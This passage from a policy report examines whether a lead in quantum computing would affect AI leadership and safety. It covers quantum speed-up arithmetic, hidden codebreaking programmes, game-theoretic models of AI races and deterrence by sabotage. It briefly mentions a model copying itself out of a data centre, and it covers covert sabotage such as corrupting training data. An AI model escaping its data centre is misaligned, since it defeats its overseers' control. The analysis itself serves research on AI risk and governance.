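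The method saves memory, but memory is not the main limit on AI training. The computer still has to process every example, and Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster. Their own examples would not need much memory on an ordinary computer, since a million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which would fit on a phone. The tasks also use simple statistical methods, which are very different from training a language model. The savings would matter more for streams of data too large to store, such as those from particle colliders. Tomašev and colleagues speculate about giving a language model an extra memory of fewer than 300 logical qubits that could record everything it ever processed, but users could make only a limited number of queries to it, and only of certain kinds.

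### When a quantum computer would beat AI chips

A simple calculation shows how long a task must be before a quadratic speed-up pays off. Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per step, the time Google's codebreaking design allows for each Toffoli gate, and an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the quantum computer needs N steps, the chip needs N². They finish together when

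N × 10⁻⁵ seconds = N² × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds

which gives N = 10¹⁰ and a running time of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The chip wins on any shorter task.

However, AI developers use many chips at once. If 100,000 chips share the work, they take as long as the quantum computer when N is 10¹⁵, so the quantum computer is faster only on tasks that would take it more than about 300 years. The table repeats the calculation for larger speed-ups, where the ordinary computer needs N³ or N⁴ operations.

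| Speed-up | Break-even time against one chip | Break-even time against 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 28 hours | About 300 years |
| Cubic | 1 second | About 5 minutes |
| Quartic | 0.02 seconds | 1 second |

The calculation simplifies in the quantum computer's favour by leaving out the time needed to load data and treating each step as a single operation. If each step took 1,000 operations on both machines, the break-even time against one chip would rise from 28 hours to about three years. Arithmetic is also much harder for a quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their imagined machine, using all 10,000 logical qubits, could do only about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second. Even if each step were one multiplication, a quadratic speed-up would not let the machine overtake a single specialised chip within two weeks.

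If each quantum step took one microsecond instead of ten, the break-even time against 100,000 chips would fall to about three years, still far longer than a training run. Adding more quantum computers would help less because Grover's search is hard to divide among them. It would take 100,000 quantum computers to bring the break-even time against 100,000 chips back down to 28 hours.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion about quadratic speed-ups, and found the prospects much better for quartic ones. Later studies of search and lattice attacks agree, according to *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

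*Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) gives a more favourable estimate for 8-SAT, a type of puzzle in which each condition involves eight yes-or-no choices. On puzzles with 179 choices, a quantum computer would overtake the best ordinary methods after a few hours, even if the ordinary computers worked in parallel. The quantum computer would need about 74 million physical qubits, roughly 150 times as many as Google's codebreaking design. Quantum computers may eventually be faster at some hard optimisation problems, but training a neural network is a different kind of problem.

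### Training data from quantum simulation

Quantum computers could help AI less directly, by producing training data. Molecules and materials obey quantum physics, and ordinary computers can only approximate the behavior of many of them. The approximations are often poor when the electrons strongly influence one another. A quantum computer could accurately calculate the properties of some of these substances. An AI model trained on the results could then estimate the properties of many similar substances without a quantum computer.

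Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be the first practical contribution of quantum computers to AI, and say it could become a "compounding strategic advantage". Some theory supports the idea. For certain problems in quantum physics, even simple models on ordinary computers can make predictions that were thought to require a quantum computer, once trained on suitable data. The same is not expected for factoring, so training an AI model on quantum results would not teach it to break RSA. NVIDIA's *Accelerating Science* urges the US government to support datasets of this kind for the next AI models, which developers would train on chips that NVIDIA sells.

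The first datasets would be small. Webster and colleagues estimate that each run would take one to four minutes for a model of electrons in a solid. At that rate, one machine would produce between about 130,000 and 530,000 results a year if every run gave a usable one. Many real molecules would take longer. A few thousand accurate results might still be valuable if they covered cases where ordinary methods fail.

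A country with such data might develop better batteries or drugs, but the data would do little to improve a model that writes software or analyses intelligence reports. The advantage might not last, because a rival could copy the dataset or buy time on another quantum computer.

### Better chips and cheaper energy

The Washington Times (2025) argues that quantum computing could free electricity for AI developers. Making ammonia for fertiliser takes 1% to 3% of the world's energy, and a quantum computer might help chemists find a better process. A process that used half as much energy would save a large amount, 0.5% to 1.5% of the world's total, but manufacturers would first have to test it and rebuild their factories, which could take decades. Ammonia plants also run mostly on natural gas, and gas saved at a plant in India would not help power a data centre in Virginia. Anyone who adopted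 the process would save energy, not only the country that discovered it.

The same applies to new materials for chips, batteries or superconductors. A quantum computer might identify a promising material, but engineers would still have to make it, test it and manufacture it at scale. A country with advanced chip factories might gain more from the discovery than the country that owned the quantum computer.

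### What a quantum lead says about AI leadership

Progress in quantum computing should barely change expectations about who leads in AI, at least into the 2030s. A codebreaking machine would need far fewer logical qubits than the 10,000 in Hoefler and colleagues' comparison. A government could therefore spend years decrypting messages with a quantum computer without being able to train an AI model any faster.

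One country may well lead in both fields, since both depend on skilled researchers, large budgets and companies such as Google that work on both. Its lead in AI would then come from these shared resources rather than from its lead in quantum computing. Quantum computers could most plausibly contribute to AI by producing simulation data, and the benefits would probably appear first in chemistry and materials science.

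A new algorithm could change this sooner than new hardware could. An algorithm that gave a cubic speed-up for most of the work of training, and also solved the data problem, would cut the break-even time against 100,000 chips from centuries to minutes. Kammerlander and colleagues list no such algorithm, but their list is selective, and nobody has proved that one can't exist.

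## What rivals can know about each other's progress

Governments can rarely inspect each other's best quantum computers. They rely on company roadmaps, scientific papers, equipment purchases, official statements and intelligence reports, and guess the rest. An actual lead is the difference between what two states' machines can do. A claimed lead is one that a state, or a company or university in it, says it has. A perceived lead is one that another government believes exists.

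In a hypothetical example, the best quantum computers in two states, Norland and Sudland, both have 200 logical qubits in 2030. The next year, a closed laboratory in Norland reaches 1,200 and begins to break encryption keys. Norland now has an actual lead but does not claim it, and Sudland's intelligence service does not perceive it and continues to report that the two states are level.

Now suppose that neither state gets beyond 200. If Norland's science minister announces that its machine has broken an RSA-2048 key, but Norland doesn't provide the factors when Sudland's cryptographers ask for them, its lead is only claimed. A lead can also be only perceived. Suppose the minister says nothing, but Norland buys forty large refrigerators for a particle physics experiment. Sudland's analysts learn of the purchase and wrongly conclude that Norland is building a codebreaking machine and is two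 years ahead. Norland might mistakenly believe the same about Sudland at the same time.

Rivals' perceptions of each other's progress can rest on thin evidence. Just Security's *The Security Stakes in the Global Quantum Race* ranks China first in public quantum investment, with more than $15 billion, but nobody outside China has been able to verify that total.

### Could a state hide the machine?

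Parker (2023), in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, argues that nobody is likely to develop a codebreaking quantum computer in secret. His first example is the leak of a 2019 Google paper reporting the first quantum calculation to outpace a supercomputer. Google kept quiet about the paper, but a month before publication a NASA employee mistakenly posted a draft on a public website. Although the draft was online for only a few hours, most experts in the field had read it by the time the paper appeared.

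One sign of a secret programme would be many leading researchers changing jobs or ceasing to publish. Few people work at the front of the field, and they know each other, so colleagues would notice. There was a similar sign in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Parker expects the sign to become less reliable as the industry grows and more of its work becomes a trade secret. Google's decision to withhold its circuits makes it less reliable still, because a rival can no longer assume that a team that stops publishing has gone to work for the state.

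Rivals could also see purchases of parts, at least while the suppliers are abroad. A large superconducting machine needs specialised parts that only a few companies make, and export licences leave a record. Once China can make a part itself, there is no export record to find. Purchases of lasers for a neutral-atom machine reveal less even when the lasers are imported, because they have many other uses.

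Electricity use is a much poorer clue than it was. Parker estimated in 2023 that a codebreaking machine might draw 125 megawatts, a large part of a coal plant's output. The standard design then had 20 million physical qubits, so each would use about 6 watts. At the same rate, a machine with half a million qubits, Google's figure, would need about 3 megawatts, and one with 30,000 would need less than 200 kilowatts. Power does not scale so neatly, since some of the power for cooling is needed whatever the machine's size, and different types of qubit have different needs. But many ordinary data centres use more than 3 megawatts, so a machine of that size would not stand out in satellite images.

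A sudden change of policy might also reveal a programme, for example if a government ordered its embassies to go back to carrying encryption keys by courier. But such changes usually have an innocent explanation too. When the United States set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for its most important civilian systems in June 2026, published estimates of how large a machine would need to be had been falling for a year, which was enough to explain the decision.

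Rivals might see no sign of a better algorithm, because developing one requires no factory. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and the agency did not admit it until 1997. The use of a known machine is nearly as easy to hide. Parker points out that chemistry and other commercial work will probably need smaller machines than codebreaking, so companies should reach useful applications first and advertise them. That makes a secret programme far ahead of industry implausible. It also means that a government could openly buy a large machine for chemistry, enlarge it, and run Shor's algorithm on it without outsiders being able to tell.

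Parker's remaining argument is that even a government would forgo a lot of money by using its machine for espionage instead of commerce. This is his weakest point, because an intelligence agency does not have to make a profit and the machine could alternate between the two uses. A state would struggle to hide a whole programme for many years, but it could plausibly hide the last step, from a large scientific machine to a codebreaking one, for months or perhaps a year or two.

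### Ultra and the value of secrecy

The owner of a quantum computer that could break encryption would want to hide it, because people who know their messages are being read change their encryption. For much of the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages enciphered on Enigma and other machines. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and the British hid their ability to produce it. Early reports credited the information to an invented spy called Boniface. Special units delivered Ultra to a short list of commanders and destroyed the copies once the commanders had read them.

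The rules also restricted how commanders could use decrypts. In the Mediterranean, the British often knew from decrypts when an Italian supply convoy would sail. Before attacking, they sent an aircraft to fly within sight of the ships, so that the crews would think it had found them. Without such a cover story, a commander might have to let a target go. Germany investigated its losses several times and decided that Enigma was secure. Even so, in February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read most of their traffic for about ten months. Britain kept the codebreaking secret until 1974.

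The owner of a codebreaking quantum computer would face the same trade-off. If it arrested every spy and blocked every deal it read about, its targets would work out that it was reading their messages, so it could safely act on only part of what it decrypted.

The comparison with Enigma fails in one important way, because Germany had no public evidence that anyone was close to reading its messages. Today, IonQ announces how many qubits it plans to deliver each year, and governments publish the dates by which they will stop using vulnerable encryption methods. Targets are replacing RSA and elliptic curves before anyone has a quantum computer that can break them, so their new messages will be safe whether or not the owner of such a computer keeps it secret. Secrecy matters even less for messages that have already been recorded, because the target cannot re-encrypt someone else's copy. The target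 can still limit the damage by withdrawing an exposed agent or changing a plan if it knows that somebody can read the old messages.

### Claims that Chinese researchers had broken encryption

In December 2022 a group of Chinese researchers claimed that a quantum computer with 372 physical qubits could break RSA-2048. They had factored only a 48-bit number, using ten qubits, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. IBM had announced a chip with 433 qubits the month before the claim, so the necessary machine seemed to exist already.

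They did not use Shor's algorithm. They took the mathematician Claus Schnorr's disputed factoring method for ordinary computers and used a quantum optimiser for one step. They conceded in their paper that any quantum speed-up was unclear. Scott Aaronson rejected the claim on his blog within two weeks. Later in 2023, Tanuj Khattar, who went on to co-write Google's 2026 estimate, and Noureldin Yosri programmed the method and assumed a perfect optimiser. Even then, it worked on numbers of up to 70 bits but failed on random 80-bit numbers.

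The second alarm came in 2024, when researchers at Shanghai University factored a 22-bit number on a machine made by the Canadian company D-Wave. Anyone could do the same on paper by trying the 309 primes below 2,048. D-Wave's machine is an annealer, which looks for good solutions to optimisation problems and cannot run Shor's algorithm. In October the South China Morning Post reported that the group had attacked "military-grade" encryption. The group had worked on three small symmetric ciphers that share a general structure with AES, but had not recovered an AES key. A Hackaday article on Valsorda's argument says that quantum computers still cannot factor 21. Researchers have published factorings of 21, but they used the answer to simplify their circuits.

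Cryptographers could correct both claims quickly because the researchers had published their methods. The decision to publish also suggested that neither method was a practical attack on RSA, since a government that had one would be unlikely to let a university describe it in a journal. Neither claim came from the Chinese government, but headlines about "Chinese scientists" made it easy to mistake a university's result for a national lead.

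### The missile gap

A mistaken belief about a rival's progress can redirect a lot of spending before anyone corrects it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960.

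President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed hardly any Soviet launch sites. But the flights were secret, so he could not use his best evidence in public. Satellites began to photograph much more of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official US estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

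By then the United States had already spent money because of its mistake. Eisenhower had increased missile spending after Sputnik. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for enough factory capacity to double the production of Minuteman missiles, although his defence secretary had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap. Belief in a gap does not explain all of this spending, since both programmes had begun earlier and the generals wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

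A mistaken belief that a rival leads in quantum computing might be harder to correct than the missile gap was. Satellite images can show launch pads but not how many logical qubits a computer has or what their error rates are. A president who learned from a spy that China's machine did not work might also, like Eisenhower, have to keep quiet to protect the source.

### What Google's proof lets others check

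Openness can correct such mistakes, but it may also help an attacker. Babbush and colleagues decided that quantum computing had advanced far enough to justify withholding the details of better attacks. They still wanted outsiders to believe their numbers, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. They made it in four steps.

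1. The researchers published a fingerprint of their secret circuit for adding two points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. They cannot swap the circuit for another one later without changing the fingerprint.
2. They used the circuit itself as the starting value for a random-number generator, which produced 9,000 test inputs. Any change to the circuit changes the tests, so they could not pick easy ones.
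3. A public program checked the circuit's size and its answers to the tests.
4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had run correctly and accepted the circuit. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the circuit.

If the circuit were wrong on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,000 tests would be less than one in 10³⁹. If it were wrong on only 0.1%, the chance would be about one in 8,000, and someone cheating could keep making trivial changes until they got a set of tests that the circuit passed. But a fault that small would not matter, because Shor's algorithm works with a circuit that is right on most inputs.

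Point addition makes up most of the computation, so a rival can be confident in the figures of 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates. The proof does not cover the figure of half a million physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware, and it does not show that Google has built anything. Everyone did learn from it that such a circuit existed and was worth looking for. Withholding the circuit delayed others only briefly, since an independent researcher had published a comparable construction by June.

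A state that wanted to prove it had a working machine could publish the factors of a very large number. In 1991 the company RSA began publishing such numbers as a factoring challenge, and nobody has yet announced the factors of the 2,048-bit one. If a government did, anyone could check them with one multiplication. A sceptical rival could also send a number of its own to be factored. Correct factors would not, however, reveal whether the method was quantum or how many keys a year the state could break.

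Ordinary computers already solve smaller factoring challenges. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By the standard formula for the best method for ordinary computers, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 30 billion times as much work.

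### Publication, private warning and silence

The case for publishing is that people who overestimate the machine an attacker needs will put off migration. Babbush and colleagues make this argument for publishing the numbers but not the circuits. They compare their approach to the way security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher tells the manufacturer, then waits for a repair before publishing, usually for a few months but longer if the flaw is hard to fix. The comparison fits poorly because replacing elliptic curves will take until the 2030s, and a secret that several teams can rediscover will not last that long. Full publication also lets outsiders find errors, which is how the 2022 claim collapsed. Google's researchers note that Aaronson has wavered between total secrecy and full openness.

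A private warning gives defenders a head start and lets experts check a result before the public panics about it. Anthropic gave such a warning about its lattice papers by sending drafts to outside cryptographers two weeks early. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic also tested whether the attack could be extended into a practical threat and found that it could not.

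But a secret leaves more clues when more people know it. The Straits Times reports that speculation grew on 29 November after an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new review panel. Hours later, the organiser of an MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which outsiders took as a sign of something serious.

A government that wants to exploit a flaw benefits from keeping it secret, and secrecy gives criminals no hint of where to look, but it also means that nobody can refute a rumour. As the talk about RSA spread, Germany's cybersecurity agency said its experts were reviewing the claims. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported this accurately, but under a headline that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked". Companies may not mind such rumours. Tom's Hardware notes a widespread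 belief that AI developers like to exaggerate what their products can do. A foreign intelligence service then has to decide whether a silent company is hiding a breakthrough or letting a rumour help its marketing.

### Reading a warning that gives no details

In August 2015 the NSA announced that progress in quantum computing meant it had to rethink its cryptography, and told suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic-curve cryptography not to spend much on doing so. This was the agency's first public admission that the threat was serious, according to The National Interest's *How the NSA Is Moving Toward a Quantum-Resilient Future*. The NSA explained so little that cryptographers wondered whether it had secretly broken elliptic curves or knew of a quantum computer. Eleven years later there is no public evidence of either. Replacing cryptography takes so long that it made sense for the NSA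 to warn suppliers early, even without a secret discovery.

The warnings of December 2026 pose the same puzzle. Valsorda called the NSA's statement "not business as usual" in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. But a routine deadline explains some of the urgency. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* points out that a rule requiring new national security equipment to resist quantum attack takes effect on 1 January, 30 days after the advisory.

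A rival should also consider that if the NSA alone had a practical attack, it would lose much of its advantage by telling everyone to change their encryption. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a foreign analyst's reasoning about this.

| What the US government knows of | Analyst's belief before the warning | Chance of an urgent warning in this case | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
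| No practical attack | 90% | 20% | 78% |
| A practical attack that only it has | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| A practical attack that others have or will soon find | 5% | 90% | 20% |

The analyst now thinks a practical attack is about twice as likely as before, but an exclusive American lead is less likely. Someone who reads the same warning as a boast draws the opposite conclusion. The joint statement published by the NSA is easy to read that way because it opens by saying that the United States has long led the world in advanced technologies. A suspicious analyst might also argue that the NSA would give up its access to foreign messages if it thought American networks were in more danger, or that the NSA was bluffing.

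Other organisations' actions may reveal more than the warning itself. Britain's NCSC still asks for the most important work to be done by the start of 2031 and recommends "a measured approach". Cloudflare, whose chief executive says he was briefed, has a target of 2027. The British date is weaker evidence of calm than it looks, because a country cannot change its encryption as fast as one company can.

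## How a perceived lead could affect the AI race and safety investment

A government may be right or wrong to believe that its rival is ahead in quantum computing. Either way, the belief affects AI only if it changes what the government or its AI developers do. The argument that it would make AI more dangerous has four steps:

1. A state believes that its rival is gaining a quantum lead.
2. The state fears that it will lose its secrets or fall behind in AI as a result.
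3. It responds by speeding up its own AI work.
4. Its developers gain speed by cutting safety investment.

The conclusion depends on all four steps happening. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, there would be a 41% chance of all four happening. At 50% each, the chance would be 6%. These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

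### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

A government could easily come to believe, wrongly, that a rival leads in quantum computing, because the evidence is thin and official estimates can be far off, as the missile gap showed. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, points out that one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other. But intelligence estimates are secret, so outsiders can't tell what either government believes.

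A state that is late to adopt post-quantum encryption has good reason to fear for its secrets, but less reason to fear for its position in AI. A quantum computer that breaks codes would not train models any faster, and old stolen model weights would be out of date. But leaders may not know this, and may have little time to check claims such as Federici's about combining quantum computing and AI.

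A state that believes a rival leads in quantum computing might speed up its AI work for two reasons. AI can search for weaknesses that ordinary computers can exploit, so it might make up for missing quantum hardware. If the state expects its rival to read its plans soon, it may also want results before that happens. Speeding up AI would still be an odd response, because the state could address the problem more directly by migrating to post-quantum encryption or funding its own quantum computer.

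Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe how an AI arms race could begin once a government focuses on how powerful its adversary's AI is compared with its own. The government then tries to get more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, all of which take time to add. Their model diagrams hypotheses without testing them, and it doesn't include a rival's quantum computer as a trigger. If developers are already short of chips and electricity, a new fear of a rival's lead might hardly speed them up.

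The link between speed and safety has more support, most of it theoretical. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) predicts that a race would move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Miles Brundage writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners. His evidence concerns commercial rivalry, which would exist without quantum computers.

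In the United States, private companies decide how much to spend on safety, so a government worried about a rival's lead would have to influence them through contracts, looser rules or direct pressure. It could also give them more money, which can pay for both faster work and more safety staff but can't replace the time for safety work that a company loses by deciding against a delay. No published data show safety investment falling anywhere after news of a rival's quantum progress.

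### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams can gain speed by taking less care, and the first team to finish gets a very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability x between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

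A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. For two teams, the result depends on what they know:

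- If neither knows any capability, not even its own, both choose s = µ ÷ 2e.
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

In the earlier example of Norland and Sudland, with e = 1 and µ = 2, Norland's capability is 1.6 and Sudland's is 1.2. If neither state knows its own or the other's capability, both choose complete safety, Norland wins by 0.6 to 0.2, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, Norland chooses a safety level of 0.8 and Sudland 0.6. Norland then wins by 0.8 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

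If each country knows the other's capability as well as its own, Norland's lead is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%. Norland does this because Sudland now knows what score it has to beat. If Norland chose 0.5, its score would be 1.1, and Sudland could win with a safety level just under 0.1. At 0.4, Norland's score is 1.2, which Sudland could match only by giving up all its safety, and then its AI would be certain to cause a disaster.

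More information can also increase safety. If Sudland's capability were 0.4, Norland would lead by 1.2 and could choose complete safety once both sides knew this. If Norland knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.8. The table gives the risk of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
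|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The safest situation is always the one in which nobody knows anything. Knowing the rival's capability adds to the danger in the two rows where µ is 2, meaning that capability counts for more than skimping on safety, but reduces it where both µ and enmity are low. A third competitor would increase the danger. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the three risks would rise to 33%, 50% and 53%.

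### When one state can read the other's messages

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams know the same amount, but a lead in quantum computing might let only one state read the other's messages. Their example can be extended to cover this case.

Suppose Sudland learns from decrypted messages that Norland has a capability of 1.6 and plans a safety level of 0.8. Sudland can then beat Norland's score of 0.8 by setting its own safety level just under 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to just over 60%. Now suppose instead that Norland reads Sudland's messages. It learns that Sudland will score 0.6, so it can raise its own safety level almost to 1 and still win, and the risk falls nearly to zero.

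When only one state can read the other's messages, the risk averaged over all possible capabilities is 33%, the same as when neither can. Being able to read the other's messages makes the race safer if the state that can do so is ahead in AI, and more dangerous if it is close behind.

If Norland finds out that Sudland is reading its messages, it gains nothing by changing its plan. Its expected payoff is s multiplied by the chance that Sudland's capability is below Norland's score, or s × (1.6 − s) ÷ 2. This is highest at s = 0.8, the level Norland had already chosen. If both states could read each other's messages, the average risk would rise to 42%. In this example, then, only the second codebreaking machine would add to the risk. With the numbers in the table's third row, however, mutual reading would reduce it.

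The calculation leaves out theft. If Sudland also copied Norland's training methods and raised its capability to 1.5, Norland's lead would shrink to 0.1. Once both knew this, Norland would choose a safety level of 0.1, and the risk would be 90%. A slow codebreaking machine would make this outcome less likely, because the methods would lose value while the machine worked through the keys.

The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It further assumes that every team correctly estimates the danger. A government that does not believe in the danger would choose less safety regardless of what its spies reported.

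### When luck also decides who wins

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores a and b, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(a − b)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the older model.

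Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of openness on risk depends on decisiveness (m), which measures how much capability, rather than luck, determines who wins the race. For the values they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the race is riskier when both states know each other's capability if m is above about 6, and riskier under secrecy if m is below that. As luck matters more, a leader whose rival is close behind gains less by cutting safety, so it quickly becomes more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour much less.

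The value of m for the AI race is unknown and may change. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as people learn what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and spending on the project soon rose steeply. If AI progress becomes similarly predictable, reading a rival's messages could become more dangerous.

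Four historical cases illustrate the model. The missile gap, a case of secrecy and a supposedly wide gap, led to a build-up. After the public launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the United States hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of information and gap, and the researchers chose them knowing the outcomes.

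Another version of the model is relevant to AI because the loser of a race may also release risky systems. If both states' precautions count equally towards preventing a disaster, each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. When enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, this can halve the safety level each chooses.

### How a quantum lead could make the race safer

A state that can read its rival's internal reports might learn, for example, that the rival's AI project is two years behind, and give its own developers more time for testing. Similarly, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got.

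However, only the state that has the intelligence is reassured by it, and decrypted messages can mislead. The rival may have planted them, or may run its real project on a network that sends nothing over a tapped cable. Analysts also have to convince leaders that good news is true, and leaders may find a warning easier to act on.

Decrypted messages could also help a state check whether its rival is keeping an AI agreement. A message ordering a forbidden training run would be strong evidence, but the state that read it could not publish it without revealing its source. The method would stop working for new messages once the rival migrated to post-quantum cryptography. Inspections would be a better way to verify an agreement meant to last ten years.

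A state that feels secure might spend more on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a capable state takes more care because it expects to win anyway. But a lead in quantum computing is not a lead in AI, so it would have this effect only if it made the state's leaders feel less threatened in general. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, argues that when states find a way to make a technology safer, they may respond by using it sooner, and so lose part of the safety gain.

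Fear of theft could benefit AI safety more reliably, because the isolated networks and limits on outgoing data that hinder spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the data centre. Post-quantum key exchange does much less for safety, since it protects data in transit and doesn't affect how the model behaves. Security projects may also take engineers away from safety research, and strict secrecy can prevent outside experts from testing the model. Extra security spending prompted by quantum fears would therefore help AI safety only if part of it paid for controls inside the data centre.

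### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had superintelligence alone might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it finished, and if every state expects this, none should try to build it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

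The mildest threat is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The more severe threats are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

A state can't credibly threaten a project it doesn't know about. It also has to distinguish an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, or it may attack the wrong site. A codebreaking quantum computer could help with both problems, since decrypted messages might reveal a project's location and purpose. The state could also use it to forge digital signatures and get malicious updates into the project's data centre.

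The quantum computer may not make spying much easier, though. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unreported flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. A quantum computer would matter more once developers had closed such routes but still used encryption it could break.

It could also make deterrence one-sided. Suppose Norland can see into Sudland's AI projects but Sudland can't see into Norland's. Norland can threaten sabotage, while Sudland doesn't know what to threaten. Sudland might then hurry to finish before Norland acts, or move its project to an isolated site, where Norland could no longer see it and might fear the worst. Migration to post-quantum encryption would have a similar effect, because rivals can't be reassured by messages they can't read. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement spying with inspections, perhaps by AI systems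 that report only whether a site is breaking the rules.

Kreps and colleagues raise several objections that apply to this plan. Karl Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs about AI determine how stable the situation is, even if those beliefs are wrong. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is close to superintelligence might attack a harmless project. He adds that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that sabotage can look like an ordinary failed training run, but a state that blames the failure on bad luck has not learned that its rivals will stop it, and may try again.

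James Fearon doubts the plan's assumption that advanced AI could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or stop every missile launched in return. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect itself from invasion and has less reason to risk a war over a data centre. The same would be true of a state that falls behind in quantum computing, provided its nuclear command system does not rely on signatures that its rival can forge.

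### Whether states would rather hold back

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this were true, racing would invite an attack by rivals and increase the risk of losing control of the AI. They add that even a controllable superintelligence would give whoever ran it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

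They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9 (about 11%).

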